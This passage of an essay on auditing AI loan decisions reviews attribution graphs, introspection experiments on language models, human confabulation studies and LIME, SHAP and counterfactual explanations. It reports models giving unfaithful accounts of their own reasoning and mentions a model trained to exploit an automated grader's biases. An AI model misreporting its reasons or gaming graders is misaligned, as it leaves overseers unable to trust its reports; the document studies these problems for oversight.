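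Because the graph describes the imitation, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers changed the real model's activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give an answer that was not a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made it answer "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, and nearly every prompt they studied had several routes working in parallel.

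For the refused loan, an analyst could take the saved text up to the word "refuse" and trace how the model produced that word. Unlike a rerun, this would examine the agent's original text. Suppose the graph showed that features for late payments activated features for dishonesty, which promoted "refuse". The analyst could test this by suppressing the dishonesty features and seeing whether approval became more likely. Deleting the missed payment from the file would show that it affected the decision, but not that the model linked it to dishonesty.

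No one should promise a supervisor this much. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas prompt is one line long, while a loan file and a chain of thought may run to thousands of words. Each word the model generates also has its own graph. If the agent had already written "I should refuse", the graph for its final decision might lead mostly back to that sentence.

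*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that fixing the attention patterns makes the graphs miss any effect that features have on attention. An analyst might see that the missed payment influenced the decision, but not why the model attended to it more than to years of regular payments.

Researchers have since extended the method to a model that takes both images and text (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) and to image generators (*DifFRACT*, 2026). *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a software library for building the imitations and the graphs. The library makes the method available to more people, but it does not show that the graphs now explain a larger share of prompts.

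### Can a simple explanation of a complex model be right?

Better tools would not produce a short and perfect account of the whole agent. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a mathematical version of Rudin's argument. It measures the complexity of a model *f* by K(*f*), the length of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose an explanation *g* is clearly simpler than *f*, so that K(*g*) < K(*f*) − *c* for a fixed constant *c*. If *g* matched *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, and K(*f*) could not be larger than K(*g*). This contradicts the assumption, so *g* must differ from *f* on at least one input.

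The mismatch may occur on only one input, which might be a file that no applicant would ever submit. Rao also concludes that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations humans can understand and negligible error together. But the proof relies on worst-case error, which for a yes-or-no decision counts one mismatch in a billion cases the same as a mismatch in every case. A simple explanation could still be right about 99.9% of real applications. Experiments are needed to find out whether one exists for the bank's agent.

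Rao shows that a local explanation, which has to fit only one file and similar ones, can be much shorter than an account of the whole model, but the proof gives little reason to expect that the short explanation will be useful. For a small enough set of similar files, the explanation is a constant, which for the loan amounts to "the agent refuses files like this". This is accurate but gives no reason for the refusal. For larger sets, the proof divides the files into small groups with a constant for each, but the stated length of the explanation excludes these constants. The proof also assumes that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, but adding the word "not" to a letter can reverse a decision.

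The missed-payment rule that fits most of the bank's reruns is a more useful local explanation. It is short and seems mostly right, provided someone also establishes which files count as similar.

A readable model can provide a short, exact reason for its decision. Rudin describes one that refuses a loan if any of several rules applies, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The model might contain hundreds of rules, but the bank needs to show an applicant only one that applies to her, because that rule alone is enough for a refusal. For an individual applicant, this is probably the best argument for Rudin's approach. If two rules apply, though, she needs to know both before she tries to fix anything.

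### Trade secrets

A readable model is easy to copy. Rudin considers this a major obstacle, because a company that sells predictions could lose its profits. COMPAS, for instance, is no more accurate than three rules about age, sex and past offences. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing their models. The obstacle is smaller for a bank that builds its own scorecard, because it earns its money from loans.

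Publishing a credit-scoring model might also help applicants game the score. Rudin replies that raising one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. This holds when an applicant pays off her debts, but not when she moves them into her husband's name.

Providers of language models mainly fear that the weights will leak. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock model. Some combinations of weights and activations might still let someone reconstruct the model, so they want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. Auditors who need full access could work at the provider's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. These safeguards seem adequate for a supervisor.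 But the bank cannot grant such access if it only rents the model, and the source code that the EU AI Act lets authorities request as a last resort would not include the activations.

### Experts, and reasons a supervisor can use

Readable models take skill and sometimes more computing time to build. Rudin admits that many organisations have no one with the training, but argues that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those explicitly designed to produce a small model take significantly longer to train. The extra time is usually acceptable for a bank, because it trains the model once and uses it for thousands of loans.

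An expert has to interpret the attribution graphs for every decision. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person usually understands a graph within one to two hours, when the method works, and that checking it can take longer. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would occupy six to twelve people for a year, even if they traced only one word in each. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes manual analysis as the bottleneck and proposes a way to group the features automatically, but it reports results for only two circuits, both about capital cities. For now, a supervisor could use graphs on a few important cases but not on a bank's whole portfolio.

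Even a correct graph does not by itself give the reason for a decision. *DifFRACT* observes that a graph is useful only if its features correspond to meaningful concepts, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own short labels very rough. Suppose an analyst finds that a feature labelled "late payment" promotes "refuse". The supervisor still has to ask whether that feature also responds to late deliveries or late trains, and whether the lending policy allows the model to use it that way. The supervisor cannot answer the second question from the graph, because the answer depends on the bank's rules.

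Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method has a very significant chance of missing important computations in a safety audit. A graph that shows no path from features linked to ethnicity to the word "refuse" would therefore not clear the bank. If an analyst did find such a path, and suppressing those features reversed the decision, the supervisor would have strong evidence against the bank.

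## Does explaining an output require self-knowledge?

An analyst who traces a refusal through the language model and a supervisor who orders reruns both study the model from outside. Asking the agent for its reasons adds something only if the agent has information about its own decision that they cannot get. "Self-knowledge" covers several abilities, but most of a structured account requires none of them.

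### Three abilities

The bank's agent can read its own log and report that it fetched the credit report, refused the loan and closed the file. Any other language model could do this with the same log, and so could a database query.

An agent may also be able to predict its own behaviour. It might correctly answer, without a rerun, that it would have approved the loan if the missed payment had not been on file. The bank can check this by removing the missed payment from the file and running the agent again.

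When an agent introspects, the internal state it reports causes the report, so the agent doesn't have to infer the state from evidence that others also have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the difference with hunger. You feel your own hunger, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you tell them. Philosophers call this privileged access.

The fields of the sample reply about the refused loan differ in what they require of the agent:

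| Fields | Ability the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Decision, inputs, model version, actions, human approvals, signature | None, because the record store and the interface fill them |
| Rules applied | None, because an ordinary program checks the policy |
| Reasons stated at the time | None, because the record store copies them from the log |
| Tested causes, confidence | None if the bank reruns the file; self-prediction if it asks the agent instead |
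| Reasons stated on request | Introspection, if the field is to add anything to what an outsider could infer |

Explaining an output does not require self-knowledge. The separate explanation system that Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed would work equally well on a model that could not produce any description of itself.

Only the reasons stated on request are in doubt. The agent might introspect, or it might read the transcript and infer a likely reason, as an outsider would. It might also repeat something it learned about itself in training, as a model does when it says it is a language model. Any of these could produce the same sentence about the debt ratio.

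Introspection also needs an internal state to report on, and the supervisor asks months after the refusal. A typical language model's computation for each word depends only on that word and the words before it. So if the bank has kept the exact model version and adds the question to the end of the full original text, the model will recompute almost the same activations before it reaches the question, and could in principle use them in its answer. But if the bank sends only a summary of the case, or the provider has replaced the model, the system cannot recreate the original state and its reply can only be an outsider's guess.

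### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

To tell introspection from guessing, researchers compare a model with an outsider that has the same evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a simple case in which a language model writes a sentence and then correctly reports its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. A different model that reads the same prompt and sentence can infer the temperature just as well, so the correct report doesn't show that the first model introspected.

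Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran a larger experiment based on this comparison. They asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their answer would be or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They trained Meta's Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both models then had to predict Llama's answers on new kinds of tasks without writing out any reasoning.

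Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so the advantage in self-prediction did not come from one model being better at the task. More training examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a third model. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%), although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

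Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. The bank's agent refuses a loan only after several tool calls and perhaps pages of reasoning, which it could hardly simulate before answering. Even a perfect simulation would only show what the agent would do. To find out why, someone would have to compare simulations of files that differ in one detail, and it is simpler to run the agent on those files.

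In the result closest to the loan case, Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behavior. Binder and colleagues trained it to predict whether a prompt such as "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer, which is a question about what influences its decisions. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether the test shows introspection. Llama could predict its own outputs better than GPT-4o can simply because Llama is more similar to itself than GPT-4o is, without introspecting. A fairer test would compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a nearly identical model.

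They made this comparison with 21 open models, whose word probabilities anyone can read. Take two sentences, S₁ and S₂, that differ in one word and of which only one is grammatical. The model's underlying preference is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

where P is the probability the model gives to a sentence. Song and colleagues then asked the model in words which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer. If models introspect, this stated preference should follow the model's own probabilities more closely than those of a near twin, for instance the same model trained from a different random start.

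The probabilities of near-twin models matched a model's stated preferences about as well as its own probabilities did. The match was also poor, with correlations no higher than 0.25 on the sentence pairs on which the models differed. A second experiment, in which models chose the likelier next word, gave the same result.

The two studies may be compatible. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, and found that the models had little ability to do so before that training. Song and colleagues used no such training, and they acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better. Unless the provider has trained the bank's agent to report on itself, the agent is like the untrained models, which performed badly in both studies.

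### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Another way to test introspection is to change a model's internal state and see whether its reports change too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with models from Anthropic, where Lindsey works. Lindsey accepts a report as introspective if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes.
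- The influence runs inside the model, and not through text the model has already written.
- The model registers that it is in this state before reporting it, so that the report is more than an impulse to produce a particular word.

Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last condition.

To find the activation pattern for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it noticed one, and added the "dust" pattern to its activations while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and named the concept correctly.

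With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency towards "yes" does not explain the result. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

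A further experiment is closer to what the supervisor wants to know. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant it. By default, the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the "bread" pattern into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on earlier internal states as well as the transcript, and an agent would need this kind of access to its earlier states to explain a past refusal. But judging whether a single odd word was intended is much easier than identifying which of several facts led to a refusal.

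In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. In Lindsey's trials, a model's state was unusual exactly when someone had changed its activations. Singh and colleagues separated the two conditions by adding trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations.

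They also set a stricter condition, that the report must come from a representation of the model's own state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations grew too large could be right every time without monitoring itself in that sense. The stricter condition matters for theories of the mind. A supervisor needs the report to identify the right cause, but could do without this condition, just as a fire inspector can rely on a smoke alarm that has no concept of fire.

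*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something had happened even when they could not reliably identify the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". An agent that explained its loan refusals in this way would name a common reason for refusing loans, such as the debt ratio.

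*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, seemed to detect injections only because they made it more likely to answer yes to any question. Opus 4.1 showed no such tendency on Lindsey's control questions, so the fault may not affect larger models. The small model could still identify which of ten sentences had received an injection with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance, but only when the injection was in an early layer, meaning an early stage of the computation. Some information about a model's internal state can evidently reach its answers, but a yes-or-no question may be a poor way to elicit it.

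By October 2026, researchers had not settled whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes from its own benchmark that leading models do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report low-level internal signals, but does not take its results as evidence for or against privileged access in ordinary models.

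The two most capable models that Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. They date from 2025, so newer models may introspect more reliably. But the model with the 20% success rate had been given a strong, artificial signal and told what to look for. A supervisor should expect less reliable introspection when asking a model why a missed payment outweighed years of regular ones.

### Training models to report their reasons

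Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to the supervisor's question by giving models reasons that the researchers knew. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights from −100 to +100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each decision-maker prefers the option with the higher score

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

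where $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute *i* and $w_i$ is the weight of that attribute. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training data never included the weights.

The models learned to choose much as intended, with the weights Plunkett and colleagues estimated from their new choices correlating with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' answers correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out guesses based on what people usually like.

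Training the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers improved their reports on the other half, raising their scores to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved their reports of weights that nobody had trained into them, with GPT-4o's score rising from 0.46 to 0.71.

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the real weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. An agent this accurate would usually be right about whether a fact counted for or against an applicant, but could easily name the debt ratio as the main reason when the missed payment weighed more.

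Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the preferences without introspecting. For the bank, how the models produce their reports may matter less than how the researchers checked them. The researchers estimated the real weights from the models' choices, and a bank with thousands of decided files could often do the same without asking its agent anything.

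Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a model to predict the results of experiments on itself. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end, then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. This is the same kind of test as deleting the missed payment from the loan file. They trained a copy of Qwen to predict the outcomes, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same task for comparison:

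| Model predicting how Qwen's answer changes | Predictions entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Copy of Qwen, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen, untrained | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that the answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed. A bank that simply asks its agent whether a detail mattered may be getting equally unreliable answers.

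The trained copy's advantage might come from its resemblance to the original model, even though it looks like privileged access. In another task from Li and colleagues, models had to describe what kind of text activates a given feature inside Llama 3.1 8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and the less similar Qwen scored 70.3. Li and colleagues think a model explains another well when the two have similar activations, which fits the objection Song and colleagues made to earlier experiments.

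The model that gave the explanations was also not quite the model being explained. Li and colleagues trained a copy and left the original unchanged, so their method is a separate explanation system built from the same model. If its provider allowed this, the bank could rerun a few thousand files with details removed, train a copy of its model on the results, and use the copy to predict which details mattered in all the other files. That would cost far less than hundreds of reruns for every refusal. Li and colleagues insist that anyone using such reports in high-stakes cases must validate them with more rigorous methods, so the bank would still need reruns for a sample of files and for any disputed refusal.

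### What a model cannot put into words

Training may not be enough if the model cannot report some of its own computation. Addition is a clear example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, and another determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

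The model probably learned the two skills separately. Training rewarded it for producing correct sums, by whatever method worked, while it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote. The school method correctly justifies 95, and a teacher could use it to check the sum. But it doesn't help predict when the model will make a mistake, because the model did not use it. Likewise, the agent's statement that 48% exceeds the limit of 45% may be a correct justification learned from text about lending, not a description of how the agent decided.

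*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers a possible account of which internal states a model can report. Its method, the Jacobian lens, looks for activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word now or later. For each layer ℓ it computes

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for the activations from which the model picks its next word at the same or a later position. The fraction measures how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ alters $h_{\text{final},t'}$. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes the effects of any one context and leaves the concepts the model is generally ready to put into words.

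In the Claude models studied, the concepts the models could report formed a small part of their internal activity. When the researchers suppressed these concepts, the models still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The models could not report the rest of their processing, which was much larger. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, compares this with the human brain, which adjusts our posture and breathing without our noticing.

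If this picture is right, the missed payment may have influenced the decision entirely through processing that the agent cannot put into words. The agent would then be unable to report the influence, however well it had learned to describe itself. Otherwise the agent could report the influence but might still leave it out. In that case, an auditor with access to the activations could use the lens to check whether words such as "unreliable" appear while the agent reads about the missed payment. In a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader, the lens brought up the words "reward" and "bias". However, the lens is only approximate, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the missed payment had no influence.

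### People also invent reasons

A loan officer may be no better than an AI system at knowing why she refused someone. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested that it might have affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

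Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about what makes people act, and are right only when the theory happens to fit. In a related study the same year, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this much as researchers now test language models. Participants judged a job applicant from a file in which the researchers varied details such as her looks and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. For most of the judgments, participants' reports of what had influenced them were inaccurate, but closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only been told which details were in the file. Participants' reports were accurate for judgments of the applicant's intelligence, perhaps because people share a correct theory of what influences those judgments.

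People will even explain choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographed faces and asked which one they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they often gave reasons for the choice, some of which cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues called this effect choice blindness.

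Some evidence about people is less negative. Plunkett and colleagues cite a study in which people's reports of their own decision weights correlated with their real weights at about 0.80, slightly higher than for the trained models, though other studies found less accurate reports. People seem to report more accurately when they compare options on a few explicit attributes, roughly as a loan officer does with a file. She may report less accurately when she is influenced by something she would never think of as a reason, such as the order of the files on her desk.

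### Is it a double standard?

If people are this unreliable, it may be unfair to demand more of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that many calls for transparent AI set a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. When a judge or an official explains a decision, we accept an account of her beliefs, aims and reasons, without asking about her neural activity. Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics of AI overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and they want automated decisions to be explained in the same terms as human ones. A supervisor who accepts "her debts were too high" from a loan officer would then need a good argument for rejecting the same explanation from an AI agent.

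One reply is that a supervisor can cross-examine and discipline a human officer. If the officer blames the debt ratio, the supervisor can ask why she refused someone else at 40%, compare her answer with her notes, and recommend her dismissal if she lied. She knows this in advance, so she has a reason to decide carefully and answer honestly. The agent has no job to lose, and the answers it gives a supervisor in one run of the model don't carry over to a new run.

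The reply is weaker on accuracy than it looks. Sanctions discourage lies and carelessness, but the shoppers in the stocking experiment were not lying, and the threat of a fine would not have made them aware that position affected their choices. Cross-examination can show that an officer's reasons are inconsistent, but it may not reveal the real ones. A supervisor can also question an agent far more thoroughly than they could question a person, with a thousand variations of the same question if necessary.

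The reply is more convincing about responsibility. An officer who gives a reason commits herself to it, and her manager can hold her to it in the next case. The agent cannot make this commitment, but the bank can make it on the agent's behalf. If the bank tells the supervisor that the debt ratio was the reason, the supervisor can treat this as a promise that the agent approves similar applicants with ratios below 45%, and test it by running some of their files through the agent. In the example, the promise would fail, because the agent still refused the applicant at 40% in almost every run.

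There are also good reasons to ask more of an agent than of a person. A blind spot in the agent affects every applicant to the bank, not only the files on one officer's desk. The bank can also rerun a file through its agent, which it cannot do with an officer, and it seems fair to demand better evidence where it is available. Zerilli and colleagues have a strong case against requiring a complete account of the computation, since no bank could give one for a language model and no officer could give one for her brain. But their comparison gives a supervisor no reason to believe the agent's account of its motives, and the experiments on people are a reason to check the officer's account as well.

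## How faithful are computed explanations?

A bank can also calculate an explanation from the model's inputs and outputs, without prompting the model to describe itself. The tested causes in the sample reply are a simple example, and financial firms already use more elaborate methods. In the 2024 UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, feature importance and Shapley values were the most widely used explanation techniques. They also report that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested insurers might deploy complex AI systems only alongside tools like these.

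All these explanations are post-hoc, because the model reached its decision without using them. LIME and Shapley values are feature attributions, which assign each input a number for its contribution to the output. Counterfactual explanations, which the Court of Justice of the European Union thought might be acceptable in CK's case, instead describe how different inputs would have changed the output.

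### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They assume that a complicated model may behave like a simple one on files close to the one in question. To explain a refusal by a credit model, the software works as follows:

1. It describes the file as a list of facts that can be present or absent, such as "high debt" and "missed payment".
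2. It makes many altered copies of the file, each with a random selection of facts removed.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original file.
5. It looks for a formula that adds up a few of the facts, each multiplied by a number, and comes close to the recorded outputs. The number for each fact is its attribution.

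In the last step, the software minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *f*(*z*) is the model's output on the altered copy *z*, *g*(*z*) is the simple formula's prediction for that copy, and *D*(*x*, *z*) is the distance between the copy and the original file *x*. The user chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance.

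Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, the attributions showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The accuracy figure had not revealed this. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

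"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, warns that if the model is far from linear even close to the file, there may be no linear formula that is faithful to it. The software can measure how badly the formula fits the model's outputs on the altered copies, so a bank that gives a supervisor LIME attributions should report the fit as well.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a general explanation method on them, called SHAP. The facts in the loan file take the place of the participants, and the model's output takes the place of the proceeds. The Shapley value of fact *i* is

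$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

- *F* is the set of all the facts, and |*F*| is how many there are.
- *S* is any set of facts that leaves out *i*. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one.
- *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only the facts in *S*.
- The square bracket is the change in the output when fact *i* joins the facts in *S*.
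- The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. (The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)

One adds the facts in sequence, measures how much the output changes when *i* is added, and averages this change over every possible order.

Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that give each present fact one number and add the numbers up. They show that only Shapley values have three properties together. The numbers plus a base value for a file with no facts equal the model's output, a missing fact gets zero, and a fact's number never falls when the model changes so that the fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination of facts. With a particular choice of weights, LIME's procedure also produces Shapley values.

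However, the theorem does not specify *v*. A credit model cannot run on an incomplete file, so someone has to decide how to fill the empty fields. They usually use values from a comparison case, called the baseline, or an average over many past files.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other, stated values and everything else had stayed the same. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and adds, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

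Ideally, a counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would give the other result. But there is no natural way to compare lowering a debt ratio by eight points with having one fewer missed payment, so which change is "smallest" depends on a measure somebody chose. Several counterfactuals can also be true of the same refusal. Wachter and colleagues think a varied selection will often help people more than the single closest one, since some facts are easier to change than others.

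A counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been £45,000", describes the model and may be poor advice. A person who raises her income to £45,000 by changing jobs has also just started a new job, which a lender may hold against her. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the effect of such changes together. Still, anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the changed file, which is a great advantage over an attribution.

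### Different explanations of the same refusal

Suppose a simple credit model refuses an applicant if her debt is high *or* she has missed a payment. This applicant has both problems, and the comparison case has neither. The model outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

High debt and the missed payment can be added in either order. Whichever is added first changes the output from 0 to 1, and the other then changes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. The counterfactual requires both facts to change, because removing either one alone would not have changed the decision. Someone who tested one fact at a time might therefore conclude that neither mattered.

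Now suppose the model refuses only applicants who have high debt *and* a missed payment. Adding the first fact, whichever it is, leaves the output at 0, and adding the second changes it to 1. The Shapley values are again 1/2 each, but now changing one fact is enough to reverse the refusal. Paying off her debts would get the applicant a loan under this rule but not under the previous one, and she could not tell from the Shapley values which rule the model uses.

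The values also depend on the comparison case. Suppose it already has high debt, but no missed payment. Under the "or" rule, the model refuses the comparison case too, so there is no difference to explain and both facts get 0. Under the "and" rule, the missed payment gets all the credit:

| Rule for refusal | Comparison case | Value of high debt | Value of missed payment | Change needed for approval |
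|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either fact | Neither fact | 1/2 | 1/2 | Both facts |
| Both facts | Neither fact | 1/2 | 1/2 | Either fact |
| Either fact | High debt only | 0 | 0 | Both facts |
| Both facts | High debt only | 0 | 1 | Either fact |

LIME has a similar weakness, which in this example depends on the weights. If LIME tries all four combinations of the two facts equally often and weights them equally, it gives each fact 1/2 under both rules. If each removed fact divides a copy's weight by ten, each fact gets about 0.09 under the "or" rule and 0.91 under the "and" rule. The scores differ because the copies with one fact removed count for far more than the copy with both removed, and removing one fact changes nothing under "or" but reverses the decision under "and".

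A computed explanation also depends on which output the bank explains. On the scorecard described earlier, high debt adds 5 points, the missed payment adds 2, and the bank refuses anyone with 5 or more. Measured against an applicant with no points, the Shapley values for the score are 5 and 2. For the refusal they are 1 and 0, because high debt is enough for a refusal and the missed payment is not.

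These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. A Shapley value divides up the difference between this applicant and a comparison case, while removing one fact shows whether the decision depended on that fact, given all the others. A counterfactual identifies changes that would have been enough to change the decision. A structured account that reports "debt: 0.5" without specifying which method produced the number is of little use to a supervisor and could harm an applicant.

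Official examples can have this problem too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote one from the insurance supervisors in which an insurer tells a customer that her premium was influenced 40% by her driving history, 30% by her type of vehicle and 20% by her location. She cannot tell from these percentages whom the insurer compared her with, or whether she would pay less if she moved.

### When methods disagree

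Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One remembered a loan denial where one method showed that a bankruptcy had contributed to the denial and another showed that it had weighed against it.

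The interviewees cared mainly about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these concerns. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common. The researchers then applied LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients (how fast the output changes as an input changes) to models trained on several datasets.

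On a seven-input dataset of criminal defendants, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement looked somewhat better, but that measure overstates agreement here because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven inputs, and any two such lists must share at least three. Disagreement was generally stronger on a 20-input dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

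In a second study, they showed pairs of conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

This does not show that most of the explanations were false, because two methods can give different numbers when they measure different things, as in the loan example. But the people using the methods evidently did not choose between them based on what they wanted to measure, and a bank with six methods available can use whichever one gives the answer it likes best.

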